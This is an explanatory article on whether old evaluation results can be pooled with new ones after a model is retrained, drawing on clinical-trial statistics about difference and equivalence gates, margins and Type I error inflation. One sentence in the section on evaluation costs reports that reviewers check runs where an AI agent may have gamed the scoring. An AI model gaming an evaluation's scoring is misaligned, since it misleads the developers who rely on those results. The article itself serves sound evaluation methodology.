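# Testing whether old evaluation results can be pooled with new ones for a retrained model

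## What does it mean to reuse old evaluation results for a retrained model?

Test-then-pool is a statistical procedure for deciding whether to combine results from an earlier study with those from a new one. The analyst first tests whether the two sets of results are similar. If they are, the analyst pools them, which means analysing them as a single sample. Otherwise, the analyst discards the earlier set and uses only the new one. Statisticians use the procedure in clinical trials, where a new trial often includes a standard treatment that earlier trials have already measured. Developers of AI models face a similar choice whenever they retrain a model, because they have many evaluation results for the previous version and few for the new one.

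A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the engineering of reinforcement learning for such models, uses the term "version acceptance" for the step where developers use evaluation evidence to decide which checkpoints to keep. Suppose evaluators have already tested an old checkpoint, and further training has turned it into a new one. The old results are the outcomes recorded on the old checkpoint, and the new results are those recorded on the new one.

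Even neighbouring checkpoints can score differently. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) tracked two training runs of a coding model with a quick test scored out of 19. No checkpoint scored below 14, but scores rose and fell between nearby checkpoints. Chance probably explains part of this movement because the test is so short. Anyone who wants to reuse old results has to distinguish such chance variation from real changes in the model.

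### Failure rates, errors and limits

In its simplest form an evaluation runs a model on a sample of prompts, and a grader marks each answer as a pass or a failure. The share of failures is the observed failure rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of prompts. What matters is the model's rate over that whole population, its true rate, and the observed rate will miss it by some amount that depends on the luck of the draw. The standard error measures the typical size of the miss. For a pass/fail rate $p$ observed on $n$ independent prompts it is

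$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

At a rate of 3%, 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.85 percentage points and 2,000 prompts give 0.38. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Miller found that when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, the correct standard error could be more than three times the simple one.

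A developer who wants to release a model often needs to know only whether its failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this threshold claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The test starts by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the limit, which is the null hypothesis. The developer may reject that assumption only if the observed rate is so low that a model with a failure rate at the limit would rarely produce it.

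Such a test can go wrong in two ways. A Type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. In a threshold claim, this is a false clearance, which means declaring a model below the limit when it is not. A Type II error is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false, which here means holding back a model that is below the limit. Power is the chance of avoiding a Type II error, so it depends on how far below the limit the model is. A test "at the 5% level" keeps the chance of a false clearance to at most 5%. That chance is highest for a model exactly at the limit and falls for models further above it.

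### Four hundred prompts against a 5% limit

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the limit on harmful answers is 5%. The old checkpoint was graded on 2,000 prompts. Its true rate is 3%, but the developer has only an estimate of that rate. After retraining, the developer grades the new checkpoint on 400 prompts from the same population, none of them used before. The figures below use a normal approximation, which replaces the exact distribution of failure counts with a bell curve.

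If the grader makes no mistakes, the cut-off that Feng and colleagues derive reduces to

$$c = L - 1.645\sqrt{L(1-L)/n},$$

where $L$ is the limit and 1.645 is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds 5% of the time. With a limit of 5% and 400 prompts, the standard error at the limit is 1.09 points. The cut-off therefore lies 1.79 points below the limit, at about 3.2%. In whole numbers, the new checkpoint passes with 12 failures or fewer.

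Suppose that retraining changed nothing and the new checkpoint also has a true rate of 3%. Its expected result of 12 failures is only just inside the cut-off, so an unlucky sample will exceed it. The chance of passing is about 60% (about 58% by an exact binomial calculation, which keeps the cut-off at 12 failures). The developer would therefore fail to show that the model is under the limit about two times in five, even though its true rate is well below it.

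| True rate of the new checkpoint | Chance of passing on 400 prompts (normal approximation) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 96% |
| 2.5% | 82% |
| 3% | 60% |
| 4% | 21% |
| 5% (at the limit) | 5% |
| 6% | 1% |

More prompts would raise the power. By the same approximation, a model at 3% needs about 630 prompts for 80% power and about 830 for 90%. But 2,000 graded results are already on file. If they counted as results for the new checkpoint, the sample would grow to 2,400, the cut-off would rise to about 4.3%, and a model at 3% would pass almost every time.

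### What fresh results cost

Whether it is worth avoiding the collection of another 230 or 430 results depends on how much each one costs. If a program can grade short answers automatically, the developer should run more prompts. Agent evaluations, in which a model uses tools to work through a task over many steps, vary widely in price. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded an average of $13 per evaluation on its cheapest benchmark and over $450 on its most expensive. The team skipped one model on the most expensive benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a single pass over a software-engineering benchmark that cost more than $2,200, and notes that a development cycle may involve dozens of passes.

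The time an evaluation takes can matter more than its cost. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation METR tracks how long a task AI agents can complete, one evaluation takes about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because broken infrastructure forces restarts and people have to check runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring.

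Expert grading is even slower. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare models' work with that of human experts on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the design called for nine per task for every model. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a working year of one expert's time if each is graded separately. OpenAI, which ran the study, also built an automated grader. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while the human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for human grading.

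Studies with human participants are the extreme case of evaluations that are hard to repeat. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices to find out whether language models helped them. METR (2026) reported that the trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models launched while it was running. METR also described skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, which strengthens the case for reuse because a developer cannot easily buy a second trial for next month's checkpoint.

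### The player who may have changed his form

Trial statisticians have argued for decades about whether to combine old data with new. *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials* (Viele, Berry and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a basketball player who has made 130 of his 200 free throws this season, or 65%. Today he takes five and makes all five. One spectator would keep today's estimate near 65% because professionals are fairly consistent within a season. Another objects that the player may have corrected his form and now be a 90% shooter, in which case using the season's record would make the estimate too low. Both are right, and the best estimate depends on how likely such a change is.

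A basketball player's form is unlikely to change in mid-season. We can be less sure that a retrained model's behavior hasn't changed, because the developer retrained it in order to change it. The retraining may have targeted something other than harmful answers and left the failure rate the same, but evaluators can't assume that.

Statisticians call the true difference between the old rate and the new one "drift". *When Should You Borrow Historical Data (or Real-World Evidence)?* (Viele and Saunders, 2019) measures drift from the observed old rate instead of the true one, which gives nearly the same value when the old sample is large. Old results move a noisy estimate towards the true new rate when drift is small, but away from it when drift is large.

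*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes using an older version's results as a starting estimate when ranking a newer version of a model. In its simulations, the old results made rankings based on a few new trials more accurate, but under some conditions they made the rankings worse.

### Two layouts

The old results discussed so far come from the model being evaluated, or at least from its predecessor. Most research on reusing trial data deals with a different arrangement, which carries different risks.

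*Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs* (Murasaki, Ohigashi and colleagues, 2026) covers both. In one, a single group of patients receives a treatment that an earlier trial has already tested, and the question is whether its effect lies below a threshold. This is the medical version of the threshold claim. The paper's model gives the old and new patients one common effect. Because the drug hasn't changed between trials, that is an assumption about patients and clinics, whereas for a checkpoint it is an assumption about the model itself, which retraining has certainly changed.

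The other arrangement is a baseline comparison, in which the claim is that a treated group differs from a current control group. In the novice trial, for example, 4 of the 77 participants with access to language models completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, but so few participants completed the sequence that the trial had little power to find one.

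Suppose a developer repeats the trial with a retrained model. The old results from the 77 say little about it, since those people were using other models. The 76 controls are another matter, because the study gave them no language model at all, and retraining cannot have changed how they performed. Murasaki and colleagues make the same point about medicine: outside control data stay usable when the old and new trials tested different treatments, provided that the patients are comparable. Xu, van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *On the two-step hybrid design for augmenting randomized trials using real-world data*, write the resulting estimate as

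$$\bar X_t - \left[(1-w)\,\bar X_c + w\,\bar X_r\right],$$

where $\bar X_t$ is the mean of the treated group, $\bar X_c$ that of the current controls, $\bar X_r$ that of the outside controls, and $w$ the weight on the outside data. Old results enter only inside the bracket.

Reusing only old control results is safer, but it improves precision less. The uncertainty in a difference comes from both groups, and old controls reduce only the control group's share. In a trial with 77 treated participants and 76 controls of similar spread, another 76 old controls would cut the standard error of the difference by about 13%, and an unlimited number would cut it by about 30%. In the threshold example, adding 2,000 old results to 400 new ones cuts the standard error by 59%, but those old results come from the model before it was retrained. Viele and Saunders say that reusing results on a new treatment,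 rather than a control, is quite rare in medicine and riskier. The one exception they know of is a paediatric trial that draws on adult results for the same treatments.

Drift also causes different errors in threshold claims and baseline comparisons. In a threshold claim, if the new checkpoint is worse than the old one, the old results lower the pooled rate and make a false clearance more likely. In a baseline comparison, where the developer is looking for a harmful effect, drift can cause the developer to miss it. If the old controls were more skilled than today's, pooling raises the control group's success rate and can hide the help the model actually gives. Missing that effect is a Type II error, so a strict cap on Type I errors doesn't protect against it.

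### The gate

Test-then-pool is meant to keep the gain and avoid the damage by running a preliminary test before using the old results. Some versions pool unless the test finds a significant difference between old and new results; others pool only if the test shows that the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of methods for using outside data in trials, points to two weaknesses. When the current sample is small, the preliminary test may miss a real difference, and the analyst then pools data that do not belong together. The preliminary test's result also depends partly on chance, and the final test keeps its stated Type I error rate only if the analyst accounts for that.

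Both weaknesses affect the developer with 400 new prompts. The developer needs to know how often the gate will admit the 2,000 old results when the old checkpoint behaved differently. The developer also needs to know whether the 5% cap on false clearance still holds when the same 400 results are used first to decide whether to pool and then to help decide whether the model passes.

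## How does a test-then-pool gate work, and why use an equivalence test?

Statisticians studied preliminary tests long before they applied them to old trial data. In 1944, T. A. Bancroft analysed a rule for estimating a population's variance from one sample when a second sample was also available, from a population whose variance might be the same or smaller. The rule compares the two sample variances with an F test, which is based on their ratio. If the first variance is significantly larger, the analyst uses the first sample alone. Otherwise, the analyst pools the two. *The Exact Distribution of a Simple Pre-Test Estimator* (Giles, 1988) describes this estimator, which became known as the "sometimes-pool" estimator, as the first of its kind to receive formal treatment.

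The estimator is biased by an amount that depends on how much the true variances differ. Giles calculated its average for two samples of 13 observations each, with a true variance of 1 in the first and a 5% test. When the second variance is only 0.1, the estimator averages 0.999, because the test nearly always detects so large a difference. When the second variance is 0.5, the average drops to 0.90, because a twofold difference is hard to detect in samples this small and the analyst often pools when they shouldn't. Moderate differences therefore bias the estimator more than large ones. Paull (1950), in *On a Preliminary Test for Pooling Mean Squares*, found that such tests also disturb the final test, often badly enough to produce wrong conclusions.

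In medicine, Stuart Pocock proposed criteria in 1976 for deciding whether an earlier control group was acceptable. According to *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, there are six criteria, and Pocock meant them for combining an earlier trial's controls with randomised controls in a current trial. In *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) say the main requirements are that the same investigators ran both studies, on similar patients, in roughly the same period. They add that real historical data only occasionally meet the criteria exactly.

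An analyst can check Pocock's criteria without looking at outcomes, whereas a gate uses only outcomes. Hatswell and colleagues recommend test-then-pool, among other methods, for cases that pass this kind of review but still need some statistical adjustment. On that view, a gate supplements a judgement about whether two studies are comparable but cannot replace it.

Most later papers cite the version of test-then-pool in the 2014 review by Viele and colleagues. In their example, 65 of 100 past control patients responded to treatment, and a new trial has 200 controls. With a preliminary test at the 10% level, the analyst pools the data if between 109 and 149 of the new controls respond. Viele and colleagues point out that this creates "cliffs". At 108 responses, the analyst ignores the old data and estimates the control rate at 54%, but one more response leads the analyst to pool and raises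 the estimate to 58%.

In their example, the analyst would also pool the unsuitable old data about 40% of the time if the true rate among current controls were 75%, ten points above the rate observed in those data.

### The difference gate

Viele and colleagues' gate is a difference gate, meaning the analyst pools unless the test finds a significant difference. For two checkpoints with observed failure rates $\hat p_{old}$ and $\hat p_{new}$ on $n_{old}$ and $n_{new}$ prompts, it works as follows.

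1. Compute the observed difference $D = \hat p_{new} - \hat p_{old}$.
2. Compute its standard error,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{old}(1-\hat p_{old})}{n_{old}} + \frac{\hat p_{new}(1-\hat p_{new})}{n_{new}}}.$$

3. If $|D| \ge 1.96 \times SE$, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Discard the old results and run the final test on the new ones.
4. Otherwise, pool the two sets and run the final test on all of them.

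Suppose the developer with 2,000 old results and 400 new ones has made the model worse by retraining it. The old checkpoint's true failure rate is 3% and the new one's is 5%, exactly at the limit. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.2 percentage points, so the gate rejects the old results only if the observed difference reaches about 2.3 points. Because the true difference is only 2 points, the observed difference falls short of that threshold about 60% of the time, and the developer pools the results.

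The cause is low power. *Revisit of test‐then‐pool methods and some practical considerations* (Li, Liu and Snavely, 2020) describes this as a drawback of the original method. With 100 new prompts, the developer would pool about nine times in ten, compared with about one time in seven with 1,600. The gate is therefore more likely to admit results from the old checkpoint when the developer has little data on the new one, which is also the usual reason for wanting the old results.

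A stricter preliminary test helps somewhat. The developer pools about 47% of the time at the 10% level and about a third of the time at the 20% level. But when nothing has changed, the gate discards good old results 10% or 20% of the time. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, a review of trials in which treatments join at different times, suggests basing the level on how far the analyst trusts the old data beforehand. There is little agreement on what the level should be, and *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) tried levels from 1% to 80%.

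The chance of pooling also depends on the formula. The standard error above allows the two checkpoints to have different rates. A common textbook version assumes they share one rate, which makes the standard error smaller here, so the developer would pool about 48% of the time instead of 60%. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* compares response rates with Fisher's exact test, which avoids the normal approximation. Whichever test the developer picks, no significance level limits the chance of pooling two checkpoints that differ by, say, 2 points. That chance depends on the sample size, and it is always high with few enough new prompts.

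### Two one-sided tests

Viele and colleagues briefly mentioned that an equivalence test could replace the test for a difference. Xu and colleagues describe a two-step design that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2019. The analyst first matches outside patients to the trial's controls on their characteristics, then combines the two groups only if an equivalence test on their outcomes succeeds. In 2020, Li and colleagues developed an equivalence gate for continuous outcomes, with formulas for its error rate and power and advice on choosing the margin.

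The margin, $M$, is the largest difference between the old and new rates that the developer will treat as negligible. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the true difference, the drift, is at least $M$ in either direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests, which Xu and colleagues trace to Schuirmann in 1987.

One of the tests deals with the possibility that the new checkpoint is worse by $M$ or more. The developer rejects that possibility if the observed difference is far enough below $M$:

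$$D < M - z \times SE.$$

The other deals with the possibility that the new checkpoint is better by $M$ or more, which the developer rejects if

$$D > -M + z \times SE.$$

Here $z$ is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. The developer pools only if both tests reject, and putting the two conditions together gives the gate:

$$|D| < M - z \times SE.$$

The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the developer pools only if both reject their null hypotheses. If the drift is at least as large as the margin, at least one of those hypotheses is true, and the developer will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, provided the standard error is right. In *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, Campbell and Gustafson (2021) describe an equivalent procedure that is easier to picture. The developer draws a 90% confidence interval around the observed difference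 and pools only if the whole interval lies between $-M$ and $M$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

Both gates pool when the observed difference is smaller than a cut-off. In the difference gate, the cut-off is a multiple of the standard error, so it rises as the data get noisier. In the equivalence gate, the cut-off is a fixed margin minus that multiple, so it falls as the data get noisier. When the evidence is weak, the difference gate therefore pools by default and the equivalence gate discards the old results by default, which is why an equivalence test is said to reverse the burden of proof. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data*, which studies a trial design built on an equivalence gate, calls the first approach optimistic and the second sceptical.

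With 100 new prompts and both checkpoints failing 3% of the time, the standard error is about 1.75 points, and 1.645 times that is 2.9 points. A 2-point margin is smaller than this, so the equivalence test's cut-off is negative and the developer will practically never pool. Under the difference gate, the same developer pools about nine times in ten even when the new checkpoint fails 5% of the time.

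With large samples, the equivalence gate can become more lenient than the difference gate. Kojima (2023), in *Dynamic Borrowing Method for Historical Information Using a Frequentist Approach*, gives an example with equal numbers of old and current controls. With 50 in each group, the equivalence gate pools if the two means are within 1.71 standard errors of each other. With 100 in each group, it pools up to 3.10 standard errors. A difference of three standard errors is highly significant, so a difference gate at the 5% level would discard the old data. The equivalence gate keeps them because the samples are large enough to show that the difference, though real, is smaller than the margin.

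Toxicologists use equivalence tests for a similar reason. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, a report on feeding genetically modified maize to rats, argues that an equivalence test has a known probability of missing a relevant difference. That probability is unknown in the traditional approach, which looks for significant differences first and interprets them afterwards, because an imprecise study may fail to reach significance.

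Yang, Liu and Evans (2026) note in *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* that "similar" does not mean "identical". The equivalence gate caps the chance of false reuse, which is pooling when the drift is at least as large as the margin. The gate is designed to allow pooling when the drift is smaller than the margin, but that drift can still bias the final test.

### How often each gate pools

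The table applies the gates to the developer's 2,000 old and 400 new results. The middle column shows how many failures among the 400 lead to pooling if the old sample's failure rate was exactly 3%. The other columns account for random variation in both samples. Their values come from treating the observed difference as normally distributed around the true difference and computing the gate's standard error from observed rates, as a developer would have to.

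| Gate | Failures in 400 that lead to pooling | Chance of pooling, new checkpoint truly at 3% | Chance of pooling, new checkpoint truly at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, 5% level | 7 to 21 | 93% | about 60% |
| Equivalence, 2-point margin | 10 to 13 | 40% | 7% |
| Equivalence, 3-point margin | 5 to 16 | 89% | 25% |

With a 2-point margin, a new checkpoint that fails 5% of the time is exactly at the edge of the margin, so the chance of false reuse should be at most 5%. The table shows 7% because the developer has to estimate the standard error from the sample. The true standard error of the difference is 1.15 points, and with that value the developer would pool only if the new checkpoint looked at most 0.1 points worse than the old one. But the samples that come close to passing the gate have an unusually low observed failure rate, near 3%, which lowers the estimated standard error to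 about 0.98 points and raises this cut-off to about 0.4 points. A checkpoint at 5% has about an 8% chance of looking less than 0.4 points worse than the old one. In about 1% of cases, it looks so much better than the old one that the other one-sided test blocks pooling, which leaves 7%. An exact binomial calculation gives a figure nearer 6%.

A simple remedy is to compute each one-sided test's standard error as if the new rate were at the edge of the margin, which is 5% for one test and 1% for the other. The cut-off for the threshold claim already uses the standard error at the limit. By the normal approximation, this change lowers false reuse to about 4.5% and reduces the chance of pooling two identical checkpoints only from 40% to 39%.

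The 25% in the bottom row is not an error in the same sense, because a developer who chooses a 3-point margin has declared in advance that a rise from 3% to 5% is negligible. In this example, that means treating a model at the limit as equivalent to one comfortably below it, and the gate offers no protection against pooling their results. Its cap applies only from 6% upwards. At 6% the chance of pooling is about 8%, again somewhat above 5% because the standard error is estimated.

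The 2-point margin has the opposite problem, because it rejects unchanged checkpoints three times in five. To pool identical checkpoints 80% of the time with that margin, the developer would need roughly 900 new prompts. But about 830 new prompts are enough to give a model at 3% a 90% chance of passing on the new results alone, so a developer with enough new prompts to pool reliably would no longer need the old results.

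### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin is therefore critical, and Li and colleagues propose basing it on how much the old and new outcome distributions overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $M$ apart, the shared area is $2\Phi(-M/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A margin of 0.25 standard deviations gives an overlap of 90%, and 0.30 gives 88%. Kojima reports Li and colleagues' criterion as a margin between these two values, with "about 90%" overlap.

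The rule makes sense for a continuous measurement such as blood pressure, but it works badly for rare failures. A single pass/fail outcome with a 3% failure rate has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A quarter of that is 4.3 points, so a rise from 3% to 7.3% would count as negligible under the rule. Applying the overlap idea directly to pass/fail outcomes is even worse, because the overlap is then one minus the difference between the failure rates, so a model that fails 3% of the time and one that fails 13% of the time overlap by 90%.

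A developer with a limit to meet could instead set the margin to the distance between the old rate and the limit, $M = L - \hat p_{old}$, which in the example is 2 points. This looks sensible, since drift up to the margin would still leave the new checkpoint under the limit. Substituting it into the condition for the first one-sided test gives

$$\hat p_{new} - \hat p_{old} < L - \hat p_{old} - z \times SE,$$

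and the old rate cancels, leaving $\hat p_{new} < L - z \times SE$. That is nearly the same test that the 400 new results would have to pass by themselves. The table's middle column shows the consequence. The developer pools with 10 to 13 failures, but a new sample with 12 or fewer passes without any help. When the old sample came out at exactly 3%, the old results can change the verdict only if there are exactly 13 failures.

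*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* studies a method that gives old control data more weight when the old and new rates are more likely to be equivalent. It chooses the equivalence bounds based on the final error rate they produce. In its example, bounds of about 4.2 to 4.4 points hold the worst-case Type I error near 5%, double the 2.5% of the same trial without old data. Holding it at 2.5% is possible only by using no old data. A developer who sets a margin this way has to state how much extra error is acceptable, which the overlap rule does not require.

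However the margin is chosen, the usual advice is to fix it before seeing the data. Campbell and Gustafson show why with an extreme case. If the 90% confidence interval for a difference runs from −0.2 to 0.5 and the analyst then sets the margin at 0.51, the interval falls within ±0.51 and the test declares equivalence. An analyst who always chooses the margin this way will always declare equivalence, so the error rate when the groups really differ is 100%. Real cases are usually less extreme, and in their simulations the error rate rises with the correlation between the margin and the data.

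Some authorities let analysts tighten an equivalence margin after seeing the results. Campbell and Gustafson quote 2001 advice from the European Union's scientific committee on medicines about a trial comparing two formulations of a drug. The conventional limits for the ratio between them are 0.80 and 1.25. If the confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15, the researchers may claim that narrower range. If it runs from 0.75 to 1.20, they may not widen the limits to fit. Campbell and Gustafson see a loophole, since researchers could always start with the widest margin and shrink it later. They cite Ng, who found that trying more and more candidate margins in this way does not inflate the Type I error, but that the chance of confirming the resulting claim in a second trial falls towards 50%.

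Campbell and Gustafson defend some margins chosen late. They argue that a valid test requires the margin to be independent of the data, and that fixing it in advance is just one way to achieve this. Their example is a trial of an inhaled insulin whose sponsor had not specified a margin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied its standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points of a blood-sugar measure, without adjusting it to suit the trial, and accepted that the drug was no worse than its comparator.

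Fixing a margin in advance also doesn't make it reasonable. Two large trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met their target with a prespecified margin, an absolute difference of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots. An FDA advisory committee later judged that margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of concerns about liver damage. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that researchers with an interest in the result should let an independent party choose the margin.

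A developer already has the 2,000 old results when the question of pooling comes up, so it is too late to set the margin before seeing any data. The developer can still set it before grading the first of the 400 new answers, which prevents tuning it to the new results. But a margin calculated from the old rate still depends on one side of the comparison. If the old sample came out low by chance, the gap between the old rate and the limit looks wider, and the margin grows. To be fully independent of the data being compared, the margin has to come from another source, such as a policy written before the old evaluation or a figure set by an outside evaluator.

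## Why does the pre-test raise the error rate even when old and new data are alike?

An equivalence gate limits false reuse, but the final test also has to keep its nominal error rate, the rate it was set up to have. Xu and colleagues proved that when the old and new data come from the same population, the error rate of the two-step design in *Design of randomized controlled confirmatory trials using historical control data* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is always above nominal. By contrast, a 5% test that always pools the old data, or always discards it, should then make a Type I error 5% of the time. According to Xu and colleagues, Yuan, Liu and colleagues had suggested that their design keeps the error rate below nominal because the equivalence test does not test the treatment's effect.

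Their proof concerns a baseline comparison, such as a repeat of the novice trial that reuses the old control group. A Type I error here means concluding that the model changes how novices perform when it doesn't.

### Three differences between three groups

As before, $\bar X_t$, $\bar X_c$ and $\bar X_r$ are the means of the treated group, the current controls and the old or outside controls. Without any old data, the developer would test the treatment effect with

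$$Y_1 = \bar X_t - \bar X_c.$$

The gate looks at the difference between the two control groups,

$$Y_2 = \bar X_r - \bar X_c,$$

and passes if $|Y_2|$ is below a cut-off $\theta$, which is the margin minus a multiple of the standard error. If the gate passes, the developer compares the treated group with the weighted average of both control groups, and that estimate can be rewritten as

$$Y_3 = Y_1 - wY_2.$$

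Xu and colleagues choose the weight $w$ that gives $Y_3$ the smallest variance,

$$w = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2)}{\text{Var}(Y_2)} = \frac{\sigma_c^2/n_c}{\sigma_r^2/n_r + \sigma_c^2/n_c}.$$

When both control groups have the same spread, this is $n_r/(n_r+n_c)$, so every control participant counts equally and the analysis is ordinary pooling.

$Y_1$ and $Y_2$ both subtract $\bar X_c$, so they are correlated. If the current controls do badly by chance, both differences go up. With three groups of equal size and spread, the correlation is 0.5. With 100 treated participants, 100 current controls and 200 old controls, it is 0.58.

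$Y_3$, on the other hand, has no correlation with $Y_2$. The weight $w$ is the slope from a regression of $Y_1$ on $Y_2$, so subtracting $wY_2$ removes exactly the part of $Y_1$ that moves with $Y_2$:

$$\text{Cov}(Y_3, Y_2) = \text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) - w\,\text{Var}(Y_2) = 0.$$

For normally distributed means, zero correlation implies independence. Whether the gate passes therefore depends on the chance errors in $Y_1$ but is independent of those in $Y_3$.

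### Where the extra errors come from

Suppose the model has no effect, there is no drift, and the current controls perform unusually badly by chance. The model then looks helpful. The old controls also look better than the current ones, so the data fail the pre-test and the developer discards the old data, which would have revealed the bad luck. The developer therefore relies on $Y_1$ in the samples where it is most likely to be misleading.

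The proof makes this precise. Divide each difference by its standard error to get $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$, and let $t$ be the gate's cut-off on the same scale. The final test rejects beyond $c = 1.96$, which gives a two-sided error rate $\alpha$ of 5%. The procedure can make a Type I error with the gate failed or with the gate passed:

$$P(\text{error}) = P(|Z_1|>c,\ |Z_2|\ge t) + P(|Z_3|>c,\ |Z_2|<t).$$

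A developer who always used $Z_1$ would have an error rate of exactly $\alpha$. The first term is that rate minus the errors $Z_1$ would have made in samples that pass the gate, so

$$P(\text{error}) = \alpha + P(|Z_3|>c,\ |Z_2|<t) - P(|Z_1|>c,\ |Z_2|<t).$$

The last two terms determine whether the total exceeds $\alpha$. The first equals $\alpha \times P(|Z_2|<t)$ because $Z_3$ is independent of the gate. The second is smaller because $Z_1$ is less likely to be extreme when the correlated $Z_2$ is close to zero. The total therefore exceeds $\alpha$, because the procedure replaces a statistic that has a reduced chance of a false positive with one that has the full chance.

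Xu and colleagues establish the inequality by writing the joint probability as an integral over the correlation and comparing the integrands. There is a shorter route through a known theorem. As *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality* (2015) recounts, Khatri and Šidák independently showed that for jointly normal variables centred on zero, the chance of landing in a symmetric strip and another symmetric convex set is at least the product of the separate chances. Here both sets are strips:

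$$P(|Z_1|\le c,\ |Z_2|<t) \ge P(|Z_1|\le c)\,P(|Z_2|<t).$$

Subtracting both sides from $P(|Z_2|<t)$ gives the required result, with strict inequality whenever the correlation is not zero.

One of Xu and colleagues' examples has 100 treated participants, 100 current controls and 200 old ones, with an outcome standard deviation of 1, a margin of 0.3 and a gate level of 10%. With no drift, the gate passes 75.7% of the time. In those samples, $Y_3$ produces a false positive 5% of the time, whereas $Y_1$ would have done so only 2.7% of the time. When the gate fails, the developer uses $Y_1$, which then produces a false positive 12.1% of the time. The overall false positive rate is 6.7%, the average of 5% and 12.1% weighted by how often the gate passes and fails.

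Changing the gate's settings has little effect on the error rate. Xu and colleagues tried margins of 0.25 and 0.30 with gate levels from 5% to 20%, and the error rate with no drift ranged from 6.0% to 6.7%. It was highest when the gate passed roughly 70% to 75% of the time. A gate that always passed or always failed would bring the rate back to 5%, because the data would no longer affect the choice of test.

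### A known flaw in crossover trials

Medical statisticians had already met this problem in crossover trials, where each patient receives two treatments in succession, half of the patients in one order and half in the other. The first treatment may still be having an effect when the second begins, which is called carryover. For years the standard analysis began with a test for carryover. If the test found any, the analyst used only the data from the first period, and otherwise used the data from both.

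In 1989, Freeman showed that the test for carryover is highly correlated with the analysis of the first period, so the actual error rate exceeds the nominal one even when there is no carryover. With carryover, the excess is much larger. Freeman concluded that the procedure was too misleading to be useful in practice. More than thirty years later, Senn reported in *Viewpoint* that people were still using it, and demonstrated the flaw again with a simulation.

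How much the error rate rises depends on which test the analyst switches to. *A two-step approach for analyzing time to event data under non-proportional hazards* (2024) simulated survival analyses that first check whether the ratio of two groups' death rates stays constant over time. If the ratio appears to change, the analyst switches from the standard log-rank test to one that weights some periods more heavily. All but one of the uncorrected procedures showed strong evidence of excess error at some significance level of the preliminary test.

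Recruiting more people after a failed gate weakens the correlation between the gate and the fallback test. The design in *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* recruits more people into both current groups if its equivalence gate fails. With treated and control groups of equal size and a very large set of old controls, the correlation is about 0.71 if hardly anyone new joins and 0.5 if the control group doubles. It approaches zero as the recruits increasingly outnumber the original controls.

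Its developers, Wied, Posch and Hilgers, report an error rate held at 5% when drift is at least as large as the margin. This need not conflict with Xu and colleagues' theorem, because the result doesn't cover the case of no drift. After pooling, they also test the treatment against the weighted average of old and current controls, rather than testing for superiority over the current controls alone. With no drift, the argument above applies to their design too, because its fallback test still reuses the controls that failed the gate.

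### A simulated trial in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis

Xu and colleagues then simulated a trial in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. They generated a synthetic patient registry resembling the Dutch ALS registry. Each simulated trial enrolled 200 patients from this synthetic registry and randomly assigned them to treatment or placebo, with survival as the outcome. Another 200 patients from the registry, matched to those in the trial on characteristics such as age and lung capacity, served as outside controls.

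Xu and colleagues measured differences in their simulation as hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which patients in two groups die. A ratio of 1, or 0 on the log scale, means no difference. The margin was 0.3 on the log scale, which corresponds to hazard ratios between 0.74 and 1.35, and the gate's level was 10%. They varied the drift from −0.7 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 and ran each setting 10,000 times.

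With no drift, the gate passed 74.94% of the time and the uncorrected procedure made a Type I error in 6.58% of runs. Chance cannot plausibly explain the excess over 5%. The observed rate is above the range that Xu and colleagues treat as compatible with a true rate of 5% (4.02% to 5.98%), and above the narrower range that the binomial formula gives for 10,000 runs (4.57% to 5.43%).

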